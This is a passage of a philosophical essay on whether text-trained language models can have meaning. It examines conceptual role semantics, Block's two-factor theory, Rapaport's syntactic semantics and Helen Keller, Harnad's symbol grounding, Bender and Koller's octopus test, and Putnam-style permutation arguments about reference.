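In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Piantadosi and Hill use conceptual role semantics to answer Bender and Koller. In the octopus test, an octopus learns to use "coconut" correctly by eavesdropping on two people, but couldn't pick out a coconut. Bender and Koller conclude from this that training on text alone cannot give a model meanings. Piantadosi and Hill object that this conclusion assumes reference is the key to meaning.

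Their argument begins with words and phrases, such as "justice" and "wit," that have meaning but no referent, or none that anyone could perceive. A perpetual motion machine can't exist, yet we know what it would be. San Francisco has no king, but we can reason about where one would live. A treaty stays in force even if someone destroys the paper it is written on, so the treaty is not the document itself.

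They then argue that reference doesn't explain our grasp of many concrete words either. A country could make its postage stamps out of clear glass, or make them too small to see or larger than a house. Intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. You know what "postage stamp" means although you can't have considered all these possible stamps. Roughly, people call something a stamp if they pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. This role also explains why the concept changes when related concepts change. When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them.

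Piantadosi and Hill locate a concept's role in the relations among a thinker's internal states. A system that assigns a high probability to the claim that people put stamps on letters so that the post will deliver them has acquired part of the role of "stamp". They conclude that we can't tell which meanings a system has from its architecture, training data or training objective. We have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

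They also explain why text might be enough to learn such relations. People's concepts shaped what they wrote, so a learner may be able to infer the concepts from the writing, much as one can build a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. Similarly, one can reconstruct the full geometry of some high-dimensional physical systems by recording how a single quantity changes. These analogies make the idea plausible, but they don't show that any model has recovered concepts this way. As evidence that models have, Piantadosi and Hill mostly cite tasks that models perform well, such as extending stories and solving quantitative problems. By their own standard this evidence is indirect, since one can't tell from a right answer which internal relations produced it. They also cite studies that compare the geometry of a model's vectors with human judgements, and these come closer to the evidence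 they ask for.

They conclude that language models probably have some important aspects of meaning, and they treat reference as one optional part of a word's role.

The examples at the start of the argument don't show that a whole vocabulary could be meaningful without referents. "Aphid-sized accordion", another of Piantadosi and Hill's phrases, has no referent, but "aphid" and "accordion" do, and we understand the phrase by combining them. So a phrase can be meaningful without a referent when it belongs to a vocabulary in which many other words have one. Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, sides with Piantadosi and Hill, but he quotes the linguist Witold Mańczak, who thought that some words can't be defined by other words. Mańczak compared them to the axioms of mathematics and said that we have to take their meaning as self-evident. "Justice" is a harder case for the critic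 because it isn't a combination of words for things we can see, but children presumably learn it partly from unfair treatment that they experience or witness.

The postage stamp example shows that a speaker doesn't need to have thought of everything her word applies to, but few people who explain meaning through reference would disagree. Piantadosi and Hill also say that having the right relations among concepts lets you determine what a word refers to. Putnam's Twin Earth is a counterexample, because two speakers' concepts can be related in the same way while their word "water" refers to different substances.

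Whether their claim about examining internal states holds depends on what a role includes. If a role consists only of relations among internal states, we can't infer from a model's training data that it lacks the role. But if roles include perception, as Harman thinks, we can infer from the absence of sensors alone that a model lacks part of the role of "red". I think the more limited version of their claim is right, that training on text doesn't by itself show that a model has no command of the relations among concepts.

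In *LLMs show language does not describe reality* (May 2026), Barenholtz makes the more radical claim that models produce language purely from relations among words, and that language probably works this way in people too. But the models' success shows at most that someone can continue a text without knowing what it is about, not that the people who wrote the text weren't referring to anything.

### Two-factor theories

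Twin Earth seems to be a problem for conceptual role semantics, because "water" has the same role for the Earthman and his double but refers to different things. Block responds by dividing meaning into two factors, conceptual role and reference. Conceptual role gives narrow content, while a further theory, perhaps a causal one, has to explain reference.

The internal factor, a concept's role, and the external factor, what it refers to, each capture distinctions that the other misses. "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" are about the same man, so they differ only in role. "Water" has the same role on Earth and Twin Earth but refers to different substances. To show why psychologists need the internal factor, Block imagines that his trousers and his twin's are on fire, and that each man is standing by a pool of what he calls water. The internal factor explains why both jump in.

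Block also thinks that a word's role determines how it refers, but not what it refers to. He borrows an example from Saul Kripke. Suppose that Moses did none of the things the Bible attributes to him, and was an Egyptian fig merchant who spread stories about himself. Most of us would then say that Moses didn't do those things, not that Moses never existed. So we seem to use the name for whoever has the right causal connection to it, even if he doesn't fit our descriptions. We can discover this by thinking about how we would reason, which makes it a fact about the name's role. The role in effect supplies a rule that gives a referent for each environment. For "water", the rule gives H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth.

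In 1992, Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore asked what connects the two factors, a sentence's role and its truth conditions, and why there couldn't be a sentence with the role of "Water is greenish" that is true if and only if 3 is a prime number. Block replied that anyone who believes in both roles and truth conditions can ask this, even someone who doesn't regard them as two parts of meaning. His earlier view seems to give a better answer, because if the role of "water" includes using the word for whatever liquid fills the local lakes, no environment will make it refer to a number.

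If Block is right, a thinker with internal understanding grasps part of meaning. But Block's roles begin with sensory signals and end with movements, so even the internal factor for "red" includes connections that a text-only model lacks. Block also claims only that the internal factor is an *aspect* of meaning. Fodor accused him of a "fallacy of subtraction", the assumption that if you take away a meaning's connection to the world, what is left must still be a kind of meaning. Block agreed that you can't subtract colour from redness and get colourless redness, but he thought the question of whether to call the internal factor "meaning" was merely verbal.

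That is a reasonable answer for human psychology, because people have both factors. A system that might have only the internal factor also raises the substantive rather than verbal question of whether that factor could exist alone. Being able to describe two aspects of something separately doesn't show that either could exist without the other.

### If every inference counts, does anyone share a meaning?

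Suppose you infer "dangerous" from "tiger" and I don't. If every inference is part of a word's role, "tiger" means something different to each of us. Fodor and Lepore argued that conceptual role semantics has no good way to exclude any inference. The obvious way is to count only those that hold because of meaning alone, such as the one from "tiger" to "animal", but W. V. Quine had seriously challenged the idea that we can separate these from ordinary beliefs about tigers. Without that separation, a word's meaning depends on its links to every other word, a view called semantic holism.

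Since no two people have exactly the same beliefs, no two people would then mean the same by any word, and nobody would mean quite the same after learning something new. If you said that tigers are dangerous and I denied it, we wouldn't be contradicting each other. Psychologists also couldn't generalise about everyone who believes that water is wet, since strictly speaking no two people would share that belief.

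Some role theorists accept holism. Rapaport, for example, holds in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics* that an expression's meaning is its role in the complete system of expressions. Others look for a set of inferences that fixes meaning without relying on the analytic-synthetic distinction, which Quine disputed. Paul Horwich proposes the basic regularities in a word's use that explain the rest of its use. This approach works well for "and", because two people can share its two inference rules while disagreeing about almost everything else. It is harder to apply to the names of animals. Block points out that if we keep only the inferences that supposedly define "cat", and leave out beliefs like "cats probably purr", the resulting meaning fits "dog" equally well.

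For ordinary words, the best reply is to replace sameness of meaning with similarity. Block suggests that a scientific account should use degrees of similarity along many dimensions, much as decision theorists replaced all-or-nothing belief with degrees of belief. What you and I mean by "tiger" could then be similar enough for us to disagree about tigers.

A critic can object that similarity has to start from something the two thinkers share exactly. To say that "tiger" leads to "dangerous" for both of us, we must already have matched your "dangerous" with mine, and the meaning of "dangerous" also depends on its role. Piantadosi and Hill cite a result that partly answers this. In 2017, Lample and colleagues aligned the word vectors of models trained on different languages well enough to translate between them, without prior information about which words matched. So one can find matching words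 by comparing two whole patterns of relations. The analogy isn't perfect, because the vectors reflect which words occur together, not which inferences people make. But it suggests that we can measure similarity without first fixing the meaning of any one word.

Holism is an objection to the idea that thinkers *share* meanings, and it gives no reason to doubt that a single thinker could have meanings of its own. If similarity comes in degrees, we also shouldn't expect a yes-or-no answer to whether a text-only model has our concept of a tiger. Its concept could be close to ours in its links to "stripes" and "endangered" but far from ours in its links to sights and sounds.

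### Does an AND-gate mean "and"?

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) challenge the theory on its strongest case, the word "and". They grant for the sake of argument that the two rules give the word its meaning and that a language model's inputs and outputs conform to those rules, but still deny that the model means anything by "and".

Their reason is that A and B in the rules are blanks. If the blanks stand for propositions, which can be true or false, the rules describe the concept of conjunction. But the same pattern exists in things that express no thoughts. An AND-gate is an electronic component that gives a high voltage when both of its inputs are high, and a low voltage otherwise. If we read "high" as "true", the gate's behaviour matches the truth table for "and". The same pattern could also describe lights that are bright or dim.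 Going further than Hattiangadi and Schoubye do, we can read "high" as "false" instead. The same gate then matches the table for "or", because its output is false only when both inputs are false. So the gate's behaviour doesn't even determine which of the two words it would express.

This is a small-scale version of Searle's point that the man in the room could treat Chinese symbols as chess moves. I think the best reply is that the gate doesn't follow the rules for "and". Under the introduction rule, a thinker who accepts A and accepts B goes on to accept "A and B", but a gate doesn't accept anything. As in Block's example about Felix, having a logical concept involves drawing conclusions, rejecting claims that conflict with what the thinker accepts, and looking for evidence when a question comes up. Piantadosi and Hill similarly say that a symbol means conjunction only if it combines in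 the right way with others, such as TRUE and FALSE.

In an isolated logic gate, only our labels make one voltage "true" and the other "false". A reasoner treats true and false differently, because its further reasoning relies on what it accepts but not on what it rejects. This difference also rules out reading its "and" as "or", since a competent reasoner who accepts only "A or B" won't infer A.

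Hattiangadi and Schoubye would answer that a model's "and" expresses conjunction only if the sentences around it express propositions, and that these sentences don't, because the model lacks the intentions that words need to have meaning. But then their conclusion depends on the argument about intentions, and the gate is just an illustration. A role theorist thinks that the surrounding sentences get their content from their own roles, at the same time as "and" does. Anyone who assumes that those sentences have no content is therefore assuming that the theory is wrong about all the other words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could fairly reply that they granted the theory only for logical words, and that its supporters still have to defend it for words like "tiger".

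They also point out that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word refers to the animal or the sports equipment. This is true of the vector a model starts with, but Borchmann notes that current models then adjust each vector to its context. The roles that matter are those of the resulting internal states, which can differ between the two uses.

The objection does show that "and" can't be meaningful by itself. A system that had only logical words and followed their rules perfectly would have no thoughts to connect with them. So a defender of internal understanding can't assume that "and" is meaningful whatever happens to the rest of the vocabulary. She needs a large network of other concepts, and has to answer the argument that one could change what all of them are about without changing any of the relations among them.

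## Rapaport's argument that syntax is enough from the inside

Even if the relations among a thinker's concepts leave open what the concepts are about, a defender of internal understanding could say that this makes no difference to the thinker. Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, has defended a position of this kind for decades. In his 1988 essay *Syntactic semantics*, which gave his theory its name, he argues that understanding a language requires interpreting its symbols, but that this interpreting is itself symbol manipulation of the kind computers do.

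In his 2002 essay on holism, Rapaport reduced the theory to three theses:

1. If a system takes in the interpretations of its symbols, the relations between symbols and interpretations become relations among symbols. Syntax can then do the work of semantics.
2. We understand one domain in terms of another that we already understand. This has to end somewhere, with a domain that we understand in terms of itself.
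3. To explain how someone understands, we need only the first-person point of view. We need an outside view only to check whether her thoughts correspond to the world.

### Taking the meanings inside

The first thesis relies on Charles Morris's 1938 definitions. Syntax is the study of relations among signs, which form a single set. Semantics is the study of relations between the signs and a second set, their meanings. Rapaport (2018), in *Computers Are Syntax All the Way Down*, calls the two sets SYN and SEM. An interpretation R pairs members of SYN with members of SEM, so R lies in neither set. But both members of every pair are in the union, U = SYN ∪ SEM, so R is a relation among the members of one set and therefore counts as syntax by Morris's definition.

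This is correct, but it holds for any two sets. We could unite the names in a telephone directory with the people they name, and the relation between names and people would then hold within a single set, but the people would still be outside the directory. So forming a union doesn't put anything into a system. For that, Rapaport needs the further claim that thinkers have direct access only to internal representatives of things. He likes the linguist Ray Jackendoff's phrase that we understand the world by "pushing the world into the mind". On this view, a representation of water, rather than water itself, joins the word "water" in the mind.

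Rapaport (2007), in *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room*, gives an example from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who proposed that people represent numbers as sequences of words, as Arabic numerals, and as something like a line on which larger numbers lie further along. The number line interprets the words and numerals by supplying the magnitude that both "seven" and "7" stand for. But all three codes consist of neuron firings in one brain, so the interpreting happens within a single system. The example makes the thesis quite believable for numbers, but the right order and spacing may be all it takes to represent them, so it is less clear that the thesis extends to water or hamburgers.

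### Where the chain of understanding ends

We often learn something unfamiliar by matching it with something familiar. But if we always understood one thing through another, we would never get started. Rapaport concludes that we must understand some domain just by being used to working with its symbols. A logician can understand a formal system this way, by knowing how to prove things in it, without having decided what its symbols stand for. Rapaport thinks this is also how we understand the language we think in.

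Rapaport answers Harnad's dictionary by saying that a brain is also a closed circle of symbols. Everything we learn about the world ends up as neuron firings in one network, yet we still understand the world. If it follows that the facts don't fully determine what our words refer to, he replies, "so be it".

The regress shows that some understanding doesn't come from interpreting one thing by another, but not that this basic understanding consists in handling symbols. Sellars considered another possibility, which Rapaport identifies with Harnad's view, that we might start with abilities to recognise things as belonging to kinds before we have any symbols for them. Sellars rejected this because he thought it commits the homuncular fallacy of explaining a mental ability by assuming a smaller mind inside that already has it. The charge seems unfair today, because a neural network can learn to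 sort pictures of horses from pictures of cows without anyone inside it who knows what a horse is. Rapaport can answer that the network's output is only one more symbol. That is true, but the ability to produce that output in the presence of horses is not a relation among symbols, and Harnad thinks this ability stops the regress.

The man in the Chinese Room is also an awkward case for Rapaport. He handles Chinese characters extremely well, so it seems he should understand Chinese in the basic, syntactic way. Rapaport avoids this result with a form of the systems reply, treating the man as only the processor. More importantly, he thinks that Searle gave the Room the wrong kind of input.

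### Cassie and the word "round"

Rapaport describes an artificial agent called Cassie to show how meaning could come from a place in a network. Cassie's "mind" is a network in SNePS, a program for representing knowledge and reasoning with it. The network's nodes stand for concepts and propositions, and labelled arrows connect them. Rapaport writes of Cassie's thoughts and beliefs. He assumes an ideal version of the program, because the actual versions have only some of the abilities he describes.

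Another agent, Oscar, tells Cassie that something is round. Cassie builds a node B1 for the something, a node M1 for the concept that the word "round" expresses, and a node M2 for the proposition that B1 is round. If the word is new to Cassie, it gets a new node as well. Later Cassie learns that round things have curved surfaces, and adds a rule:

∀x (Round(x) → HasCurvedSurface(x))

The rule uses the same node M1, so Cassie can now infer that B1 has a curved surface. For Cassie, the meaning of "round" is M1, and M1 gets its content from its position in the whole network. Each new rule about round things therefore adds to what "round" means to Cassie.

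Suppose Oscar was talking about a plate. In the sense of denotation that Rapaport takes from Sellars, the word "round" denotes the plate and other round things. But the plate is not a node, and Rapaport says that Cassie can't deal with this relation, because only another agent has access to it. Oscar can say that Cassie's "round" denotes the plate, but he doesn't have the plate in his head either. He has nodes for the plate and for Cassie's word, and he links them. Rapaport accepts that Oscar, too, has no access to the relation between his own nodes and the plate. Similarly, when Oscar calls something Cassie said "true", he is only saying that he believes it too.

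So an observer can state the denotation of Cassie's words, but only in terms of his own concepts. The words can still have denotations, but Rapaport claims that denotation isn't needed to explain how Cassie understands. He compares "Snow is white" with Lewis Carroll's line "All mimsy were the borogoves". The sentence about snow connects with Cassie's existing concepts of snow and whiteness. For Carroll's line, Cassie has to create new nodes for "mimsy" and "borogoves", which have almost no connections. Cassie would understand the line better after reading *Through the Looking-Glass*, where Humpty Dumpty explains the words. These differences in connections account for the difference between understanding a sentence well and understanding it badly, without referring to actual snow.

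Rapaport's argument doesn't cover everything we might want to explain about a person who understands a word. Block's two men, with their trousers on fire, jump into pools because of what they believe about "water". To explain why jumping in puts out the fire, we have to mention the liquid. Rapaport can reply that this is part of checking the men's thoughts against the world, not part of explaining their understanding. Someone who thinks that understanding a word includes dealing successfully with the things it names won't accept that division.

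### The fax machine and the patient

If links are what matter, then a system that handles a message without linking it to anything shouldn't understand it. Rapaport gives the example of a patient who carries a message from a doctor to a dentist. The doctor and the dentist understand the message because they can link it to what they know about medicine. The patient knows no medicine, so he can't make those links, although he may deliver the message perfectly. A fax machine converts text into electronic signals and back, but it has no knowledge to link the text to. Rapaport says that the patient and the fax machine both seem to be in a Chinese Room. He thinks that if the machine converted the page into a code that it could link to a store of knowledge, we might have an "intelligent" fax machine that had escaped from the Room.

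Unlike the fax machine, the patient presumably knows that the message is about his health, and could recognise some of the words. Neal Jahren, a critic of Rapaport, described a messenger who passes on news about an alligator without knowing what an alligator is. To the messenger, it is only something his friends were talking about. Jahren, who had seen alligators at the Denver Zoo, thought his own connection with the word was the same kind as the messenger's but led to richer representations. That fits Rapaport's view that understanding comes in degrees, with the patient near the bottom of the scale and the fax machine not on it.

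Rapaport reports that a SNePS program used these links to work out a meaning for "brachet" from passages of Thomas Malory's tales of King Arthur. In the story, a white brachet runs into the hall beside a deer, a knight picks it up and rides away with it, a lady says it is hers, and it bays. The program also had some background knowledge, for example that only hounds bay, that people can pick up only small things, and that people want only valuable things. It arrived at "a small, white, valuable dog (a hound) that can bite, bay, and hunt". The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines the word as "a kind of hound which hunts by scent".

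The program reached a good definition of a word that nobody had defined for it, though it treated the colour of one dog as part of the meaning. This is internal understanding in a small way, because the program used its knowledge of other words to define the new one. But it relied heavily on a sentence about hounds and baying, written by people who already knew what hounds were. The program shows how a network can extend the meanings it has, if it has any, but not how it got its first ones.

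Both of Rapaport's examples concern a message that fails to connect with the rest of a system, not a whole system that fails to connect with the world. The dentist understands the message because of what he knows about teeth, but he has also spent years looking at them. Rapaport attributes the dentist's understanding entirely to internal links, but the example fits equally well with the view that those years of looking at teeth are part of the explanation.

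### Helen Keller at the well house

One of Rapaport's examples is Helen Keller, who grew up deaf and blind and was, in his view, locked in a sort of Chinese Room. One day her teacher, Anne Sullivan, spelled "w-a-t-e-r" into one of Keller's hands with finger signs while water poured over the other. Keller later wrote that in that moment "the mystery of language was revealed to me". She thought the key was learning that everything has a name.

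According to Rapaport, this discovery let Keller sort her concepts into representations of words, representations of objects, and a relation of naming between them. All of these were inside her. The finger signs and the water caused different neuron firings, and the firings from the water came to serve as the meaning of the firings from the signs. Rapaport models this in SNePS and concludes that a computer could learn a language in the same way.

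Keller had felt water all her life, but until that day she lacked a certain organisation of what she had sensed. This supports Rapaport's emphasis on internal relations, but it doesn't show that the organisation would have been any use without the sensing.

In 2010 the philosopher Jason Ford replied in "Helen Keller Was Never in a Chinese Room". He pointed out that Searle's man has no chance to associate any Chinese character with experiences or memories of what it stands for. Keller did, because she felt the water while Sullivan spelled the word. If someone gave the man a few characters while putting his hand in water, he could at least begin to guess that they meant "water", "wet", "cold" or "wet hand". Ford said that with enough such experiences the man could learn Chinese, but he would then no longer be in Searle's room.

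In *Yes, She Was!*, Rapaport (2010) denies ever claiming that the man in Searle's Chinese room could learn everything about hamburgers by reading about them. The man, or rather the whole system, must also have the sensory input that the robot reply provides, so that the character for "tree" and an image of a tree can arrive together. Rapaport thinks Searle made the robot look hopeless by sending the camera's signals to the man as more Chinese characters. Searle elsewhere described a vision system that prints out a sentence saying that a car is coming. Rapaport replies that a sensible system would encode the car differently from the word "car" and would move out of its way.

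This concession means that the theory doesn't promise understanding from words alone. Jahren had worried that "red" in such a network would be only a node with links to "colour", "apple" and so on. Rapaport answered that this account left out a crucial link, to a node for the sensation of redness. A model that has only received text has no sensor to supply that node. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, says it is not at all clear that language models understand natural language, although he thinks their successes suggest that our recorded texts contain many features of intelligence.

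But the theory doesn't require a connection to actual things either. In a 1988 passage that he later quotes, Rapaport allows that there will be causal links between a computer's "mind" and the world, but he doesn't think they are necessary for understanding language, since the system has no access to them. The theory needs internal sensory symbols, which would play the same role whatever had caused them. Of Coelho Mollo and Millière's five kinds of grounding, Rapaport requires the sensorimotor kind, which stays inside the system, but not the referential kind.

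Ford also insisted that the experiences must be *meaningful* before the program does anything with them. Rapaport asks what this could mean. In his view, a symbol or a neuron firing acquires meaning by association with others. Some of these associations may be innate; if not, the first things we sense become the background for interpreting everything later. Searle would say that brains have the causal power to produce meaningful states, but Rapaport finds this circular or empty until someone explains what that power is.

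Rapaport is right about Searle, but Ford could have meant something simpler. The water felt cool to Keller before she had a word for it, and it isn't obvious that feeling cool consists of associations with anything else. Rapaport says in the same reply that he has been avoiding the question of what it feels like to understand. If genuine understanding requires feeling, we can't tell from his theory whether Cassie could have such understanding.

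The cognitive scientist Cem Bozşahin later asked how Keller could have known which hand held the word and which held the meaning. He argued that she could not have known in a real Chinese Room, where only formal symbols come in. Rapaport replies that both were syntax for Keller. The water reached her "room" only as neuron firings that represented it, and their role distinguished them from the firings for the word. The roles can even be reversed. Rapaport grew up in New York City and didn't meet a real rabbit until much later, so for years the word "rabbit" and pictures of rabbits were the reality he started from.

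Rapaport could have said more about what makes the roles different. After the well house, Keller could use the finger signs to ask for water, or to tell someone about water that was no longer there, but she didn't use water to ask for finger signs. A theory of internal roles can describe this difference because it shows up in what she did with the two representations. This answers Bozşahin's question, at least as far as telling names from what they name.

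Bozşahin (2018), in *Computers Aren't Syntax All the Way Down*, also argues more generally that computers need something besides syntax to run at all. His example is the Turing machine, the simple abstract computer that Alan Turing defined in 1936, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. The table can mention moving left, but at some point the machine has to move left, and this is an action, not another symbol that needs interpreting. Bozşahin thinks this is how a computer avoids an infinite regress of interpretation.

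This is a fair correction to the slogan that computers are nothing but syntax. But it does little to explain how symbols get their meaning, because moving one square to the left isn't about anything. Bozşahin himself says that we would still need an empirical theory of content, and that calling the mind a computer doesn't provide one.

### Does this answer Searle?

Searle's third premise is that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, and by "semantics" he meant that thoughts are about things, such as hamburgers. Rapaport treats meanings as internal, so his "semantics" covers relations between words and other internal states. Syntax could be sufficient for those relations without being sufficient for a thought to be about a hamburger. Ford complained that the two men were using the same words for different things, and on the first thesis he seems to be right.

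Rapaport replied that his definitions are more general than Searle's and include them. He used the example of "lawyer" and "attorney". We can say that the two words have the same meaning, which is a semantic explanation, or that one can replace the other in ordinary contexts, which is a fact about syntax. But two nonsense words could also be interchangeable in every context. Interchangeability therefore shows at most that the words mean the same, if they mean anything, and not that they are about people who practise law.

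Rapaport also grants that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics if "semantics" refers to external meanings. In 2025 he used the word this way, for relations between a system and the world, and classed conceptual role semantics as syntax. In that sense of the word, he and Searle agree on the third premise. So the first thesis doesn't refute Searle, and only seems to because it uses "semantics" in a different sense.

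Rapaport argues that if syntax isn't sufficient for external meaning, nothing else is either, because humans and computers are "in the same boat". Searle dismissed the robot's camera as only supplying more symbols, but our eyes only supply more neuron firings. Rapaport concludes that since we do understand language, internal relations must be enough for the only understanding anyone has, and a computer could have such relations too. Searle needs to explain why neuron firings are different, and his appeal to the brain's causal powers doesn't do that.

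Rapaport's conclusion doesn't follow, however. He assumes that our understanding can't depend on anything we have no access to, but memory can. Whether I remember locking the door or only seem to remember it depends on whether I locked it, and I can't now go back and look. Understanding might similarly depend on causes that the thinker can't inspect.

It is also odd to say that Keller had access to neuron firings but not to water. The firings were part of how she felt the water, but she never felt the firings themselves. Rapaport uses arguments from illusion to claim that we are directly aware only of internal things, but many philosophers reject those arguments, and the "same boat" argument depends on them.

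Even if we grant all this about access, we can't conclude from the human case that internal relations are enough on their own. Rapaport agrees that objects in the world presumably cause our concepts. Keller's neuron firings had the organisation he describes, but water had also caused some of them, so we can't tell from her success whether the organisation would have been enough without the water.

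## Whether relations among symbols can fix what they are about

Rapaport was willing to accept that the relations among a thinker's symbols might not fully determine what the symbols refer to. An argument that goes back to the 1920s holds that they determine almost none of it. If the argument works, a system could know the links among "water", "wet" and "lake" perfectly even though nothing in those links connected any of the words to water.

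### Harnad's elementary symbols

Harnad thought the only way to escape the circle of dictionary definitions was to give some words a connection to the world that doesn't run through other words. His proposal starts from our abilities to discriminate, which means judging whether two things look the same and how much they differ, and to identify, which means giving one name to everything in a category, such as calling every horse "horse". He suggested that we discriminate by comparing "iconic representations", internal copies of the shapes that things project onto our senses. These copies aren't enough to identify a horse, because there are too many of them and they shade into one another. For that we need "categorical representations", which keep only the features that reliably separate horses from mules, donkeys and anything else we might confuse with them. We have to learn most of these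 features, and Harnad thought neural networks were a natural candidate for how we do it.

The names of such categories are the elementary symbols. Someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn from the dictionary entry for "zebra" and could identify a zebra the first time she saw one. Harnad thought that combining elementary symbols in this way could produce the rest of language. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes the result as a collaboration, because a purely symbolic system can combine names but can't link them to objects, while a pure neural network, as Harnad saw it, can link names to objects but can't combine them.

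This explains how someone could apply a word reliably, but reliable application doesn't fully settle what the word refers to. A horse detector may also respond to a good statue of a horse, and the Earthman's water detector would respond to XYZ exactly as it does to H₂O. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the proposal fails because a copy of a horse's shape is just another representation, as is the image of a football in their own example. That seems too harsh. The ability to sort actual horses from actual donkeys is not itself a representation, and it rules out many interpretations, such as that "horse" means a prime number.

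Harnad had accepted that a grounded robot might not be conscious, and he later decided that grounding was not enough for meaning either. In *Doing, Feeling, Meaning and Explaining* (2011), he calls a robot's ability to point to an apple, or to describe what "truth" refers to, "just doing". He thinks meaning combines such know-how with what it feels like to have it. His example is the sentence "I've lost a pound", which feels different to the speaker depending on whether she means money or weight.

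In the comments, Judith Economos replied that wondering idly whether it will rain next Thursday doesn't feel like anything to her, and so doesn't feel different from wondering about Wednesday. She just knows which day she was wondering about. Harnad asked what this knowledge could consist in, if not a feeling. Neither could settle the matter by introspection. But even if Harnad is right that the two senses of "pound" feel different, that doesn't show the feeling is part of the meaning. The feeling could just as well result from having meant one thing rather than the other.

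### The octopus

Bender and Koller's 2020 octopus test gives Harnad's first-language learner a much better source than a dictionary. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never been on land and knows no English, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns, and after a while it can predict how B will reply to almost anything. O then cuts the cable and begins answering A in B's place.

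O handles small talk well. Then A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends B the instructions, and asks how it worked and what could be improved. B would have built one. O doesn't know what rope or coconuts are, but has noticed that B often answered such messages with something like "Cool idea, great job!", and so sends that. Bender and Koller say that if A is satisfied, it is because A gives the reply its meaning. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. O has nothing useful to say. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got no usable advice either.

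The bear case was a poor prediction about behaviour, since current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. They don't test it cleanly, because most were trained on more than text, but the octopus also had far less language to learn from than any language model. It heard only two people's conversation, which may never have mentioned bears, while a model's training text includes safety leaflets and accounts of bear attacks.

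The octopus argument still fully holds as an argument about reference. If O, the octopus, had read all those leaflets and told A to hold the sticks overhead and back away slowly, the advice would work because A knows which objects are sticks. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are about something outside language, and O only ever receives the expressions. Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, regards the octopus as essentially a variant of the Chinese Room, and says that its lack of causal contact with the world bears on reference, which is only one part of semantics. He adds that large bodies of text somehow mirror the world. This is the obvious weak point in Bender and Koller's case. O never observes what the words refer to, but people work out many things they never observe, and perhaps a clever enough octopus could find the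 only arrangement of things that fits everything A and B have said. To rule this out, one has to show that more than one arrangement would fit.

### Newman and Putnam

The main idea comes from the mathematician Max Newman's 1928 criticism of Bertrand Russell. Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts, because our perceptions share that pattern with their causes. Two sets share a structure if we can pair their members so that related members of the first always go with related members of the second.

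Newman objected that this knowledge would be almost empty. In logic, any collection of ordered pairs is a relation, even if nobody could describe it except by listing the pairs. Suppose a hundred thoughts are related in some pattern. We can match them one-to-one with any hundred physical objects and call two objects "related" whenever their partners are. The objects then have the same structure as the thoughts. So saying only that *some* relation among physical things has a certain structure tells us nothing about the physical world except how many things it contains. Russell wrote to Newman accepting the point.

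Newman's objection shows that a match between symbols and things is too easy to find. Putnam, who had argued with Twin Earth that the surroundings help to fix reference, used similar reasoning to show that there are too many matches. Suppose you have an interpretation that makes all the right sentences true. Shuffle the things in the world by some permutation π, so that a name that referred to a now refers to π(a). Then adjust every predicate to compensate, so that a relation R gives way to

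R′ = {(π(a), π(b)) : (a, b) is in R}.

A sentence that was true because a stood in R to b is now true because π(a) stands in R′ to π(b). "And", "not", "every" and "some" do not need to change. So every sentence keeps its truth value, although nearly every word may now refer to something else.

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam gave a version that covers all possible circumstances, not only the actual ones. He reinterprets "A cat is on a mat" so that "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees in any situation where some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree. Where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words keep their usual reference. Where no cat is on a mat, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to quarks, and since no cherry is on a quark, the sentence is false, as it is on the normal interpretation. The new interpretation therefore makes the sentence true in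 exactly the same situations as the normal one. So even knowing every circumstance in which a sentence would be true doesn't determine what its words refer to.

### Three people in order of height

A language with three names and one predicate is small enough to check completely. Call the people T, M and S, for tall, medium and short. "Ana" normally refers to T, "Ben" to M and "Cleo" to S. There are nine sentences of the form "… is taller than …", including ones like "Ana is taller than Ana". Three are true: Ana is taller than Ben, Ana is taller than Cleo, and Ben is taller than Cleo. The other six are false.

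There are six ways to assign three names to three people. For each assignment, the table lists the pairs that "taller than" must cover for all nine sentences to keep their original truth values. The last column shows what happens to the three true sentences if "taller than" keeps its real meaning.

| "Ana" | "Ben" | "Cleo" | Pairs that "taller than" must cover | Still true if "taller than" means taller than |
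|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | M | S | T–M, T–S, M–S | 3 of 3 |
| T | S | M | T–S, T–M, S–M | 2 of 3 |
| M | T | S | M–T, M–S, T–S | 2 of 3 |
| M | S | T | M–S, M–T, S–T | 1 of 3 |
| S | T | M | S–T, S–M, T–M | 1 of 3 |
| S | M | T | S–M, S–T, M–T | 0 of 3 |

If we can reinterpret the predicate freely, all six rows work equally well. Someone who knew every truth expressible in this language, and every inference in it, would have no evidence about which person is Ana. But if "taller than" has to mean taller than, only the first row works, and we can identify everyone from the sentences.

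This depends on the relation being lopsided. If the only predicate were "differs in height from", every row would survive even with the real relation, because each of the three people differs in height from the other two. Relations identify things only when the pattern has no symmetries, meaning that any reshuffling changes it. A vocabulary of fifty thousand words with millions of links is much less likely to be symmetrical than a group of three people. Lample and colleagues successfully matched word vectors across languages, which suggests that real vocabularies are irregular enough for relations to identify words, at least approximately.

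So the argument doesn't show that structure is useless for fixing reference. Once the relations are fixed, structure can determine nearly all of what the symbols refer to, but what fixes the relations is still disputed.

### What could hold the relations in place

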